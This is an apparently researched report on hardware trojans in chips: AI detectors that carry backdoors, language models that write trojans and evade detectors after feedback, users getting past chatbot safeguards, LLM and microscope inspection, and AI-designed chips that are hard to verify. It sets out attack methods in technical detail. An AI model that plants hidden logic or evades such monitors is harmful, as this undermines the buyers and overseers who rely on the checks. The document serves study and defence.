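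In the best runs, the attack worked on 100 per cent of the marked circuits, and it also got past a leading defence against backdoored models. The detector worked about as well as before on circuits without the signature, so a buyer who tested it on a standard benchmark would see a good score and have no reason to suspect tampering. If an AI company supplied both the chip design and the model that inspects it, a clean verdict from that model would be very weak evidence that the design had no hidden logic.

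### Chatbots that insert trojans

Until recently, planting a trojan required someone who understood the design. To find out how far chatbots had changed this, researchers at NYU Tandon, New York University's engineering school, ran the AI Hardware Attack Challenge over two years at CSAW, the school's annual student security event. Teams had to use generative AI to insert a flaw into an open-source chip design of their choice and demonstrate its effects. The altered design had to run in simulation and pass synthesis. Teams also had to submit every prompt and response so the organisers could see how much of the work the AI had done.

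*Hammond Pearce*, NYU Tandon's profile of one of the researchers, describes the results. The most effective entries were automated tools that analysed a design, chose a place for the trojan and wrote it with little human help. Their trojans included backdoors into protected memory, circuits that leaked encryption keys, and logic that crashed the system under certain conditions. Two entries came from undergraduate teams who knew very little about chip design or security, and both produced flaws that standard scoring systems rate as medium to high severity. Participants found the chatbots' safeguards fairly easy to get around.

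Brooklyn Eagle's *Brooklyn researchers warn AI can be weaponized to plant flaws* (2025) calls these trojans "undetectable", which is too strong. The university calls them hard to detect, and a severity score measures how much damage a flaw can do, not how hard it is to find. The university's account also doesn't mention a comparison group that worked without AI. The undergraduates' success is still informative, because people with so little background would probably have struggled to produce a working trojan without AI.

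In *Unleashing GHOST* (2024), GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 wrote trojans for several designs, and a machine-learned detector consistently missed them. The detector failed partly because its training had included nothing similar. Sreekumar, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *TrojanGYM* that its developers had trained it on just 23 public designs and that nobody had retrained it on trojans of the new kind.

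Sreekumar and colleagues built a better detector by having GPT-4 make four infected versions of each of 884 clean designs, one for each type of trojan, and training on the clean designs and the 3,536 infected ones. They used four neural networks, one for each type, and called a design infected if any of the four flagged it, which also gives each clean design four chances to set off a false alarm. The detector caught 7 of 14 GHOST trojans, or 50 per cent. The paper's headline figure of up to 60 per cent leaves out trojans that subtly change the chip's results, which the detector could hardly tell apart from clean designs.

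The team then tested this detector against trojans written by four language models: GPT-4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.3 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model had to insert four types of trojan into a small memory, an AES encryption circuit, a serial port and a RISC-V processor, for 64 cases in total. The four types were designed to produce wrong results, leak data, disable the circuit temporarily, or waste power. The models had four attempts at each case and were told after each one whether the detector had caught the trojan.

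The models evaded the detector in 12.5 per cent of cases on the first attempt and 36 per cent after four attempts. Almost all the improvement after the second attempt came from Claude Opus 4.5, whose rate rose from 12.5 to 68.75 per cent. Each of the other models finished at 25 per cent.

The paper presents the 36 per cent evasion rate as a 64 per cent detection rate, which overstates the detector's performance. In about 40 per cent of all cases, the attacker failed because the code did not compile or failed its tests, which had little to do with the detector. Of the roughly 38 cases with working code, 23 escaped detection and 15 did not, so the detection rate among working trojans was about 40 per cent. Claude Opus 4.5 evaded the detector in 11 of its 16 cases and produced faulty code in four, so the detector caught only one of its 12 working trojans.

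More capable models would probably make fewer coding mistakes. But the experiment makes the attacker's task easier in one respect, because the models could consult the detector they had to beat. A real attacker might have to guess which detector the buyer uses, though many are public and anyone can run those.

Thangellamudi, Saravanan and colleagues (2026), in *CITADEL*, concentrated on making trojans that fit naturally into a design. They gave GPT-5 a map of how data flows through the circuit and a public catalogue of hardware weaknesses. GPT-5 ranked the weaknesses by how well they suited the design, a researcher chose one and picked a signal to attack, and GPT-5 wrote the trojan. The team made 15 trojans this way, three in each of five designs. All of them compiled, survived synthesis and worked when the team triggered them. None disturbed the circuit during simulations with up to 100,000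 random inputs.

A hundred thousand inputs is not many, however, and the one trojan whose code the team prints is less stealthy than the result suggests. It makes an AES circuit process old data instead of a new block, so the encrypted output is wrong. If the circuit finishes each block before it loads the next, as it would in ordinary use, the trigger depends on only 16 bits of the data and key. Random data would therefore set it off about once in 65,536 (2^16) blocks. An AES block is 16 bytes, so about one block per megabyte would be wrong, which a customer would soon notice. A test with 100,000 complete random blocks would have activated the trojan 1.5 times on average and had only about a one in five chance of missing it. Either the team was lucky, or many of its random inputs did not load a new block.

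Thangellamudi and colleagues also write that their trojans consistently evade existing detectors. However, they report results for compilation, synthesis and simulation, but not for tests against those detectors. CITADEL is therefore better evidence that GPT-5 can write working trojans than that the trojans are hard to detect. Given the same instructions, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4 often produced unstable logic or triggers that fired too easily.

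Sreekumar and colleagues used the older GPT-4 because they expected GPT-5 to refuse such requests. CITADEL used GPT-5 to generate 15 trojans, although the team reports that some other models blocked the work entirely. Whether a model refuses evidently depends a good deal on the request. Refusals also don't protect against an AI system that plants a trojan without being asked.

### Language models as inspectors

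A language model can also search RTL for trojans, and it has some advantages over the older tools. It doesn't need a golden reference, it can take account of what a circuit is supposed to do, and it can explain its verdict. *TrojanWhisper* (Badawy et al., 2024), an early study, found that GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro identified every trojan in its basic test without a false alarm. The models scored between 0.82 and 0.98 out of 1 at pointing to the lines that contained the trigger, but only between 0.32 and 0.46 at finding the payload.

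The team then altered the code and repeated the test. Gemini's verdicts were still all correct, but GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 now each found 85.7 per cent of the trojans, and a third of Llama's alarms were false. All three models became less accurate at locating the trigger and payload. Since 85.7 per cent is six out of seven, the test may have involved very few trojans.

A University of Missouri system called PEARL attracted more attention in 2025. TechRadar's *AI can detect malicious chip vulnerabilities with a 97% success rate* reports that PEARL gives a general language model at most a few worked examples and asks it to judge a piece of Verilog. It was up to 97 per cent accurate with GPT-3.5 Turbo and about 91 per cent with DeepSeek-V2, whose weights are public. TechRadar introduces trojans as changes made during manufacturing, but PEARL reads source code, so it can't detect changes made to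 the chip at the factory. Imaging is used to find those. The Missouri team also tested PEARL partly on Trust-Hub, whose trojans tend to be easy to spot in the code.

GPT-3.5 Turbo was already an old model in 2025, so its success at a task that experts find hard is odd. *AttackonCTF* (Rostami, Singh and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation that may also apply to other tests. The paper examines HackTheSilicon, a contest in which people and AI systems search chip designs for planted flaws. Language models found 83 per cent of the flaws, but largely by comparing the text with the original design and noting what had changed. When the researchers rewrote 10 per cent of the code without altering its function, the models' accuracy fell by 50 per cent, and when they rewrote all of it, accuracy fell by 78.6 per cent.

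Comparing a design with a clean original works well when one exists. Open-source designs have clean originals, which models may also remember from training. A chip that an AI system has designed from scratch has no clean original, so an inspector would have to reason about what the code does, an ability the contest failed to measure.

*VeriChat* (Saha, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant from the University of Florida that combines a language model with conventional engineering tools. The assistant answers questions about hardware security with the help of 28,221 articles and can run programs on a design that the user uploads. A human expert checked its answers to 40 questions and found that 87.73 per cent of the factual claims in them were correct. This is VeriChat's best-known figure, but it is not a detection rate. The evidence on detection is a single demonstration.

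For the demonstration, the team planted a trojan in an S-box, a component of AES that replaces one byte with another. The trigger is a particular sequence of three bytes, after which the circuit leaks a secret key through a status light, one bit at a time. VeriChat's search had four stages:

1. A syntax check found no errors or warnings.
2. Synthesis revealed seven flip-flops, or one-bit memory cells, that an S-box has no use for.
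3. VeriChat wrote a simulation that fed the circuit random bytes, then a near miss, and finally the exact trigger sequence. The key appeared on the status light.
4. A formal verification tool showed that the circuit could break the rule that the light must stay off.

This method is sensible because conventional tools check what the language model flags as suspicious. A reader can rerun the simulation and see that the key leaks, without having to trust the model.

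It was an easy case, though. The planted registers had names such as "trojan_armed" and "trig_cnt", and the trigger sequence was written out in the source code, where VeriChat could read it. Engineers know how much memory an S-box should contain because it is a small, standard component, but they would not know the right number of flip-flops for a newly invented circuit. The trigger is also only 24 bits long, so a tester who fed in a billion random bytes a second and watched the light would hit it after about 17 milliseconds on average.

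The formal step is also weaker than it looks. VeriChat needed three attempts to write a suitable rule, and the tool then reported a violation at step 1. A three-byte trigger can't arrive that quickly, so the tool probably began from a state in which the trojan was already armed. The simulation had also already shown that the trojan worked.

A fairer test would have one group write the trojans and another search for them. The *AI-based Hardware Attacks (AHA!) Challenge*, a contest at the IEEE HOST hardware security conference in May 2026, used this format. Red teams used language models to hide trojans in small benchmark circuits, and blue teams used language models and other tools to find them.

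### One trojan in 10,000 modules

Suppose that a detector really is as good as PEARL's headline figure. It wrongly flags 3 per cent of clean modules and misses 3 per cent of trojans. (PEARL's 97 per cent is overall accuracy, which does not reveal how the errors divide between the two kinds, so this is only an illustration.) A company uses it to screen 10,000 modules, the separate blocks of code from which engineers assemble chips, and exactly one contains a trojan. On average, the results would be:

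| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains the trojan | 0.97 | 0.03 | 1 |
| Clean | 299.97 | 9,699.03 | 9,999 |
| All modules | 300.94 | 9,699.06 | 10,000 |

The company gets about 300 false alarms and probably one real detection. The chance that any particular flagged module contains the trojan is 0.97 ÷ 300.94, or about 0.3 per cent. Overall accuracy is almost meaningless here, because a program that passed every module without checking it would be right 99.99 per cent of the time.

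Research papers rarely run into this problem because trojans are common in their samples. The training set for *TrojanGYM*'s detector contained four infected designs for every clean one. With that mixture, more than 99 per cent of the imaginary detector's alarms would be correct, even though its error rates are the same.

Screening is still worth doing because it reduces the search from 10,000 modules to about 300. If an engineer needs a day to clear each one, a team of ten could finish in six weeks, which is reasonable for a weapon or a power station. A second detector, if its errors were independent of the first one's, could cut the list to about nine false alarms, with a 94 per cent chance that the trojan was still on it.

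Independence is hard to achieve, however. Two detectors trained on the same benchmark tend to miss the same trojans, and two copies of one language model may make the same mistakes. An attacker who has tested a trojan against the first detector has probably tried the second too. If the trojan evades detection as often as Claude Opus 4.5's trojans did, the chance that the first screening flags it falls from 97 per cent to about 31 per cent, and the company would still have its 300 false alarms to investigate.

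In practice, the company wouldn't know whether there was a trojan to find. If there was a 1 per cent chance that one of the 10,000 modules was infected, it could expect about 31,000 false alarms for each real one over many such batches. Engineers who have cleared hundreds of innocent modules and never seen a trojan may well become careless. They also have to work out what the flagged logic is for, which takes much longer than a day per alarm if an AI system wrote the module and nobody at the company has ever understood it.

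## Comparing a finished chip with its design files

To catch a change made at the factory, an inspector has to take a chip apart and compare it with its design files. In one respect this is easier than searching source code for trojans, because the inspector can check whether each part matches the design without understanding the circuit.

### The Bochum experiment

In 2023 Puschner and colleagues tried this on four real chips, one from each of the 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometre generations of manufacturing technology. Smaller numbers mean smaller, more tightly packed transistors. The areas they examined held 3,410,580 cells in total.

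The team couldn't add trojans to chips that had already been made, so it changed the design files instead. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* (2023) explains that Thorben Moos, who had designed the chips for his doctorate, made the changes. A chip would seem to contain an extra logic gate if its file showed empty filler in that gate's place, or a replaced gate if the file named the wrong type. The people searching for the differences didn't know what Moos had changed or where.

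Each chip had ten such differences at random positions, four added cells and six replaced ones. (One of the team's slides swaps these two numbers, but its results table and a later reanalysis both give six replacements.)

The searchers milled and etched away the silicon from the back of each chip to expose the lowest layer, then took several thousand pictures with a scanning electron microscope. Software stitched the pictures together, lined them up with the layout and cropped out an image of each cell. Where the layout showed filler, the software looked for vias, the small metal contacts that a working gate needs, which appear as bright dots. It compared every other cell with a reference picture of the same type, which would reveal, for example, a NOR gate where the layout showed a NAND gate.

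| Chip | Cells | Area (mm²) | Imaging time | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 2.089 | 34 hours | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 1.848 | 23 hours | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 1.052 | 53 hours | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 0.962 | 36 hours | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 |

The team found 37 of the 40 changes, and all three misses were replaced cells on the 28-nanometre chip. It also raised 517 false alarms, about one for every 6,600 cells. (The university's announcement counts only about 1.5 million cells, which would roughly double the rate.) Even on the 28-nanometre chip, about one flagged cell in 52 was a real change.

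These alarms are also quicker to clear than alarms about source code. Dust or debris affected 161 cells, and an engineer can recognise a speck of dust without knowing what the circuit is for. But dirt can also hide cells, and on the 28-nanometre chip a single hair can cover a whole row of them.

The changes did not form a working trojan, so the result is hard to convert into a chance of catching one. A real trojan may need several cells, and finding one of them would be enough to start an investigation. The team found half of the replaced cells at 28 nanometres. If each cell had an independent 50 per cent chance of detection, a trojan made of five replaced cells would escape only about 3 per cent of the time. But a competent attacker wouldn't pick cells at random. The pictures also show only the lowest layer, so this method would miss a trojan made by rerouting the wires above it without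 changing the cells.

### Gates that look the same

Puschner's team suspected that poor image quality explained some of the misses. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* went back to the same pictures to find out whether better microscopes would solve the problem. Its method reduces each type of cell to a pattern of vias, using up to 50 copies of the cell to filter out dirt and noise. It then lines up two patterns and scores their similarity:

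similarity = matching vias ÷ all vias in both cells.

For two types of OR gate with 16 vias between them, 12 of which match, the score is 0.75. Identical patterns score 1.

With this method, the researchers found all 24 replaced cells, including the three that the original team had missed. False alarms about replacements fell from 343 to 91 on the 28-nanometre chip and from 136 to 30 on the 90-nanometre one. On the 65-nanometre chip they rose from 6 to more than 5,000, because the software misclassified bright flecks in the pictures as vias. The researchers suggest using both methods together, since they tend to fail for different reasons.

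However, some gates with different functions have identical via patterns, so sharper pictures of the vias would not tell them apart. The 28-nanometre cell library had five such pairs, and the 90- and 40-nanometre libraries had one each. Most pairs consist of a gate and its logical opposite, such as an inverter, which turns a 1 into a 0, and a buffer, which passes the 1 on unchanged.

An attacker could use these pairs to defeat a processor's permission check. In the layout of Ibex, a small open-source processor, the researchers swapped two inverters and buffers at 28 nanometres. The check then always succeeded, so any program could read protected memory. At 65 nanometres, they needed three swaps of a different pair of gates. They did not manufacture either version. Neither has a trigger, so a tester who tried a forbidden operation would see it succeed. The researchers say a version with a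 trigger would need considerably more swaps.

A designer can defend against this by telling the synthesis and layout tools not to use the nine cell types that make up the 28-nanometre pairs. For Ibex, this increased area by only 0.013 per cent and power use by only 0.022 per cent. The factory would still have those cells in its catalogue, but the design would contain nothing that the factory could secretly replace with them. However, the designer has to be willing to do this before the chip is manufactured.

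### How long would an AI chip take?

The area that the Bochum team photographed on the 28-nanometre chip was just under one square millimetre. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, measures 814 square millimetres. At the same rate, one microscope would need:

814 ÷ 0.962 ≈ 846 times as long

846 × 36 hours ≈ 30,460 hours ≈ 3.5 years.

The number of false alarms would also grow with the area. The original method would produce about 305,000, and one person spending a minute on each would need about two and a half years of full-time work to clear them.

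These figures are probably too low because the H100's transistors are much smaller than those of a 28-nanometre chip. If inspectors needed pixels half as wide, they would have to record four times as many, and the imaging would take about 14 years at the same speed per pixel.

The simplest way to shorten this is to use more microscopes. Twenty would cut three and a half years to about two months. They can't all examine one chip at once, but a buyer could sacrifice twenty copies and photograph a different part of each. That works if the copies are identical, which is a reasonable assumption when the trojan is in the masks that print every chip. It would not reliably detect a few altered chips slipped into a shipment.

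Some microscopes scan with dozens of electron beams in parallel. One with 61 beams, each as fast as the Bochum microscope, would finish in about three weeks. Ruhr University Bochum also mentions microscopes built for chips, clean rooms and machine learning, which would mainly reduce errors and the time people spend on false alarms. Newer chips can also be prepared for the microscope. *Full Chip Backside Delayering of 10 nm Node Integrated Circuits* (DiBattista, Chivas and colleagues, 2025) describes stripping whole chips from the back with an ion beam and chemicals.

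Inspectors could also photograph only the most sensitive part of the chip. Photographing one per cent of the H100 would take about 13 days, but inspectors would have to know where a trojan would do damage.

With these improvements, a government that buys a hundred thousand identical AI chips could afford to inspect a sample. It is harder to see how a factory could do the same when its controllers contain dozens of different chips from different suppliers. Inspection also destroys the chips, so those that go into service are always uninspected copies.

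### Changes to the silicon itself

A factory can also change what a transistor does without changing its shape. Pure silicon conducts poorly, so factories add small amounts of other elements, called dopants, which make some regions positive and others negative. The pattern of these regions determines how each transistor behaves. In 2013, Georg Becker and colleagues showed that an attacker could swap the dopants in parts of a gate to fix its output permanently at 1 or 0, without changing any wires or shapes.

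Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues (2014), in *Stealthy dopant-level hardware Trojans*, tried this on a design derived from the random-number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. Computers use such numbers as secret keys. The last stage of the generator encrypts a 128-bit value c with a 128-bit key K, both of which keep changing:

r = AES_K(c).

Without the trojan, an outsider has a one in 2^128 chance of guessing the result r. The trojan fixes all of K and all but n bits of c at values the attacker chose, so the attacker has only 2^n possibilities to try. With n = 32, that is about 4.3 billion, which would take about four seconds on a computer that tests a billion a second. The output still looks random to anyone who doesn't know the fixed values, because AES scrambles even very similar inputs thoroughly. The output passed a standard set of randomness tests from the US standards agency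 NIST.

The generator also tests itself whenever the chip powers up by processing a known input and comparing a 32-bit checksum of the results with a stored value. Becker and colleagues passed this test by choosing fixed values that give the right checksum, which takes a few billion tries in simulation. The self-test would still detect ordinary manufacturing defects, so it wouldn't seem suspiciously weak.

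Intel left scan chains and test ports out of this part of the chip because an attacker might use them to read secret numbers. This is sensible, but it leaves an inspector with only the self-test to rely on.

The trojan changes four of the 32 transistors in each affected memory cell. With n = 32, it affects 224 cells and so changes 896 transistors. Becker's team thought the changes would be extremely difficult to see under a microscope. A year later, Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues (2014) showed in *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* that such changes can be seen, because metal contacts above differently doped silicon differ in brightness under an electron microscope or an ion beam. They demonstrated this on a purpose-built test chip whose circuits used the same principle as the trojan.

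So dopant trojans are visible, but looking for them is expensive. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) cites an estimate that good pictures of the contact layer cost 16 times as much as pictures of a metal layer. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* also says that uniformly good pictures of this kind would probably be costly and difficult to get across a whole chip. An inspector who already suspects the random-number generator could examine only that part.

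### Leaking a key through power use

Becker's team used the same technique to build a covert channel. A chip's power use varies slightly with the data it processes, and attackers have long used these variations to work out secret keys. Designers of secure chips therefore try to make power use independent of the data. One way is to compute every signal together with its opposite and use a random bit to choose which wire carries which.

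The trojan altered two gates in a circuit of this type, an S-box for AES. For one combination of inputs, the altered gates create a partial short circuit. They still give the correct output but use more power, whatever the random bit is. In simulation, an altered gate used about twice its normal power when this happened, even at a very high clock speed.

To read the key, the attacker records the chip's power use while it encrypts known data. An S-box handles one byte of the key at a time, so there are 256 possible values. For each value, the attacker predicts when the extra power should appear, then checks which prediction fits the recording. The prediction for the correct value had a correlation of up to 0.997 with the simulated power use, clearly higher than for any other value. Several common attacks worked no better on the altered circuit than on the original, so a laboratory that used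 them to certify the chip would find no new weakness.

The simulation left out electrical noise and the other circuits that run at the same time on a real chip, so an actual attacker would need more measurements. The attacker would also need to get close enough to measure how much power the chip uses, which is realistic for a bank card or a stolen radio but much less so for a controller inside a guarded power station. The attack is an impressive way to leak one key, but it would not give anyone control of thousands of machines at once.

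Inspectors can look for trojans by comparing a suspect chip's power measurements with those of a chip they know to be clean. Becker and colleagues note that this typically detects only trojans larger than a thousandth to a ten-thousandth of the original design. On a chip with 1.5 million cells, a trojan would typically need at least about 150 cells to be detected, and this one altered only two gates.

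### A trigger made from a capacitor

A trigger that waits for a long series of events normally needs a digital counter, which can take hundreds of gates. *A2* (Yang, Hicks and colleagues, 2016) replaces the counter with a few transistors and a capacitor, which stores electric charge. The trigger is about as large as a single gate. The factory places it in empty space on the chip and connects it to a wire that rarely switches in normal use.

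Each time that wire switches, a little charge flows into the capacitor and then gradually leaks away, so occasional switching does nothing. An attacker's program can make the wire switch many times in quick succession, which fills the capacitor faster than it drains. Once the capacitor is full, the circuit forces a memory cell in the processor to a new value, and the program gains full privileges. The team had a processor with this trojan manufactured, and the attack worked. A varied set of ordinary test programs did not trigger the trojan.

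Simulating the design can't reveal this trojan because the factory adds it later, and testing the finished chip is unlikely to reveal it because the trigger is so rare. Comparing microscope images with the layout is more likely to work, because A2 is an extra component in a place where the layout shows none. The Bochum team found all 16 added cells in its tests, even at 28 nanometres, but those were ordinary logic gates that nobody had tried to disguise. Some filler cells are themselves capacitors, so an attacker might be able to disguise the trigger as one.

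### Leaving no room for a trojan

If an attacker needs empty space, a designer might prevent the attack by leaving none. A contest that began in late 2022 tested this idea on layouts for a 7-nanometre process. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* (Knechtel, Eslami and colleagues) describes how 23 designers in four teams defended six encryption circuits against three attackers. The defenders spent an estimated 3,240 hours and the attackers 1,080.

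The defenders made their layouts smaller and denser while keeping the circuits fast enough and within the factory's manufacturing rules. Neither side could use filler cells, which defenders can pack into gaps but attackers can easily remove. The attackers had 36 trojans, which leaked data, corrupted results or wasted power, and inserted them with the automated tools that engineers use for late corrections to a layout.

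Most attacks in the contest had problems. Usually the trojan fitted but the altered layout broke manufacturing rules, so a factory probably couldn't have made the chip. But no team blocked every trojan. In one circuit, the winning team had eliminated every gap of 20 or more adjacent free sites, the organisers' measure of an easy target. The attackers still inserted a data-leaking trojan without breaking any manufacturing rules, by letting their tools move existing gates aside.

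After the contest, the attackers improved their methods and tried again on the layouts of the three best teams. Of 108 attempts, 18 succeeded without any violations, compared with one before. The attackers also repaired some of the other layouts by hand and concluded that, with such repairs, 84 per cent of all the attempts could fully succeed. Each automated attack took tens of minutes.

The 84 per cent figure measures only whether a trojan fits. The attackers did not try to avoid detection, and Knechtel and colleagues acknowledge that tests of a finished chip might expose the trojans. The trojans added less than 0.5 per cent to the number of cells, but in a circuit of 10,000 cells that could still mean nearly 50 extra cells. If a microscope can produce clear images at 7 nanometres, they should reveal at least some of these. The contest couldn't test this because nobody manufactured the layouts.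 Packing a chip tightly makes an attack harder, but a buyer who distrusts the factory still has to inspect the finished chip.

### Two chips with undocumented access

Researchers have found undocumented ways into chips on sale by sending them commands and measuring how they respond. One example is the ProASIC3, a military-grade chip from the American company Actel, which Microsemi later bought. *Breakthrough silicon scanning discovers backdoor in military chip*, a 2012 paper by Skorobogatov and Woods, describes how they explored the chip's JTAG test port and found functions that the documentation didn't mention. One function required a key, which they recovered by analysing the chip's electrical emissions while it worked, a method attackers also use to steal secrets.

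Microsemi denied that the function was a backdoor and said that the chip had no feature designed to bypass a customer's security. The company said that the function was an internal facility for factory testing and failure analysis, that it was disabled by default in every chip it shipped, and that customers could protect it with their own passcode. It also said that it could not confirm or refute the finding because the researchers had not given it the necessary technical details.

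The FM11RF08S is a chip for contactless cards, such as hotel keys, made by Shanghai Fudan Microelectronics. In 2024 Philippe Teuwen of the French security company Quarkslab found that it responded to undocumented login commands. He recovered a secret key that these commands accepted, and it was the same on every card of this model he examined. Anyone who knows this key and has access to a card for a few minutes can work out the owner's keys and copy the card. Teuwen found another shared key in the previous model, and that key also worked on some older cards from European manufacturers.

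A patient researcher could find these functions because they responded to commands on an ordinary interface. Sending commands this way would not have revealed a function that responded only to a 128-bit trigger.

Examining either chip under a microscope would probably not have revealed the hidden access. The access seems to have been part of the manufacturer's own design, so the chip would have matched its layout. Even a perfect comparison of every cell and wire would also miss a trojan that an AI system writes into the RTL, because the layout would contain it too.

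Inspectors could instead reconstruct the netlist from their pictures and search it for suspicious logic. They would face the same problem as someone reading the source code, but without the names and comments that make code easier to follow. A buyer who already has the design files gains nothing by doing this. Photographing the chip is worthwhile once somebody has established by other means that the design is clean, because inspectors can then check whether the factory built that design.

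## Chips designed by AI, and whether checking is easier than designing

When an AI system designs a chip, people or other programs have to verify that the design contains no hidden functionality, even though they did not design it themselves. AI safety researchers disagree about how hard it is in general to check work done by others, and recent AI-designed chips provide some concrete cases to debate.

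### A processor from 219 words

In March 2026 Verkor, a chip design start-up, announced a processor that an AI system had designed. *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) describes how the system of the same name uses language models to write code, run the usual design programs and pass tasks to subordinate agents. The team gave it a 219-word requirements document, along with standard manuals and tools. Twelve hours later the system had produced a finished layout for a processor called VerCore.

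The document specified a simple design that follows RISC-V, an open standard for processor instructions, with a target clock rate of 1.6 GHz and an average of at most 1.5 clock cycles per instruction. It also required the system to check its work against Spike, a program that simulates how a RISC-V processor should behave.

Design Conductor first wrote a proposal, and a subordinate agent reviewed the multiplier by tracing instructions through the processor one clock tick at a time. The system then wrote each module and its tests, ran whole programs on the simulated processor, and compared the registers and memory with Spike's. One comparison failed because the processor executed an instruction it should have discarded after a jump. The agent traced the fault by searching the recorded signals. Once the test programs passed, it reworked the circuit to run faster and generated the layout, and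 it went back to the code when timing reports showed a problem.

VerCore had reached 1.48 GHz, a little short of the target, when the team stopped the run. On a standard speed test it performed about as well as an Intel Celeron from around 2011. Tom's Hardware compares the agent's 12 hours with the 18 to 36 months that commercial chips take, but this comparison favours the agent because VerCore is so small. Without its caches it covers 2,809 square micrometres, so about 290,000 copies would fit on Nvidia's H100. According to daily.dev, the team had verified the design in simulation but had not manufactured it. The layout also uses ASAP7, a research model of a 7-nanometre process that no factory offers.

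Krishna and colleagues found that when the document left out the limit on cycles per instruction, the agent sometimes produced a processor that was significantly slower at handling branches, the points where a program chooses between two paths. A processor that averaged 2 cycles per instruction instead of 1.5 would be 25 per cent slower at the same clock rate but would still match Spike on every value. When the document included the limit, the agent added a cycle counter to its tests and met the target.

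Nothing suggests that the agent was hiding this weakness. It worked on what the document let it measure and neglected something an experienced engineer would have treated as a requirement without being told. Customers also assume that a chip has no hidden functions, which is much harder to measure than speed. The comparison with Spike would miss a leak through power use, and probably a dormant trojan too.

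### What AI designs in late 2026

Two months later, the team described a much larger project. *Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) reports an 80-hour run in which an updated system designed an accelerator, a circuit that speeds up a language model, with 5,129 arithmetic units. The first version needed a very precise specification, but the new one can write its own. This saves engineers a lot of work. It also makes the specification less useful to a suspicious buyer checking the design, because an agent that hid something in the chip would also have written the description of what the chip is supposed to do.

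The main suppliers of chip design software also sell agents. *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* (Downing, 2026) reports that Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens make varying claims about their agents' autonomy, but that all the agents "answer to older tools". An agent may write the code, but a conventional simulator or timing program still determines whether it works. The agents are also largely built on Nvidia's technology, so a compromise of that technology might reach customers of all three companies.

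Cadence claims its ChipStack AI Super Agent operates at "Level 5 autonomy", according to Electronic Specifier's *Industry’s first fully autonomous AI chip design engineer*. The term comes from self-driving cars, where it means the car never needs a driver. Engineers can still inspect and guide the agent, but it interprets the specification, writes the RTL, plans the tests and fixes the bugs. If a customer let it run alone, the same system would both write and check the design.

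*Silicon is starting to design silicon* (Shilov, 2026) includes OpenAI's Jalapeño chip in an account of how chipmakers use AI. Using AI can mean that a model suggested a few test cases or that it wrote most of the RTL, and a model has much more opportunity to add a hidden function in the second case.

AI agents still fail at most complete chip designs. In October 2026, Nvidia and the start-up ChipAgents released a benchmark on which the best agent, built on Anthropic's Fable 5.1, scored 16.6 per cent, according to The Information's *Nvidia and ChipAgents Launch Evaluation For AI-Powered Chip Design*. *报道：英伟达、ChipAgents推出AI芯片设计评测*, from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, reports that the benchmark is harder than earlier ones because it covers the whole design process. ChipAgents sells design agents itself, and its chief executive would not say whether Nvidia was an investor or a customer.

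*IC-Atlas* (Wong, 2026) reports somewhat better results from 396 runs in which six agents tried to turn a specification into a layout. Of the designs, 25 per cent of the digital ones and 35.2 per cent of the analogue ones qualified.

Low scores like these offer little protection against trojans. An agent that can't finish a whole chip may still be able to add a few dozen gates to one that people designed, and language models have already written working trojans when researchers asked them to. But with scores this low, engineers will probably stay closely involved in AI-designed chips for now, which gives them a chance to notice something odd.

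### Honest mistakes that pass the tests

*AIChipBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents' mistakes get past testing. Four agents made 9,136 attempts to write or speed up RTL for accelerators that run small language models. These circuits produce text one token (a word or part of one) at a time and store intermediate results for later steps. An error in the stored results may not show up in the output immediately.

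To demonstrate this, the team built a small circuit that saves a result twice if the next module is too busy to accept it. The stored data was first wrong at step 2, but the circuit did not choose a wrong token until step 6, so a tester who compared only the first five tokens would have passed the circuit.

In the benchmark, 148 designs passed every test that the agents could see and then failed the final checks. Of 69 designs that passed the final checks, 45 (65 per cent) failed when the team tried new inputs and conditions. As far as anyone knows, none of the agents was trying to deceive the testers. A buyer of a completely new chip might not have a reference program like the one the testers used, which gave the exact output and stored data for every step.

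When agents could see from the tests which stored value inside the circuit went wrong first, their success rate was 25 to 47 percentage points higher than when they could see only wrong outputs. Buyers could ask for the same kind of access, but they would need to know what the stored values should be.

### How much people still review

In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026), a person set the goals, proposed directions, approved work and decided when to stop, while agents wrote and verified the processor's RTL. For part of the project, GPT models or Claude Opus 5.5 coordinated design and review, and a Qwen model did the implementation.

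In the Design Conductor 2.0 report, Krishna and colleagues call human review "the major bottleneck". The only remedy they have found is for designers to think through the main constraints on power, speed and area beforehand. This makes the result more likely to meet its targets, but it doesn't give reviewers more time to look for functions nobody asked for.

AI-designed chips are hard to check because there is so much code to read. For one of the tasks in *AIChipBench*, agents that started without a working design added a median of 34,300 lines of RTL in the versions that passed, and each attempt was limited to 30 hours. At an assumed 200 lines an hour, a reviewer would need about 170 hours, or more than four working weeks, to read one such design. A company that wants to sell its chip quickly will be tempted to read the test results instead.

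### Circuits that nobody can explain

Some designs would be hard to review even with plenty of time. Radio-frequency chips send and receive signals in phones, car radars and satellite links, and engineers have traditionally designed them by hand. *AI-designed radio chips look like QR codes and beat human ones* (Toohey, 2026) summarises work by Kaushik Sengupta of Princeton University, who taught an AI system to design these chips without human templates. The system explored designs by playing against itself, much as AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go. It now produces a structure ready for manufacture in about six minutes.

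The layout of one amplifier has none of the usual symmetry, so Sengupta compares it to an arbitrary pattern or a QR code. Yet the prototypes beat the best silicon circuits on bandwidth, power and efficiency.

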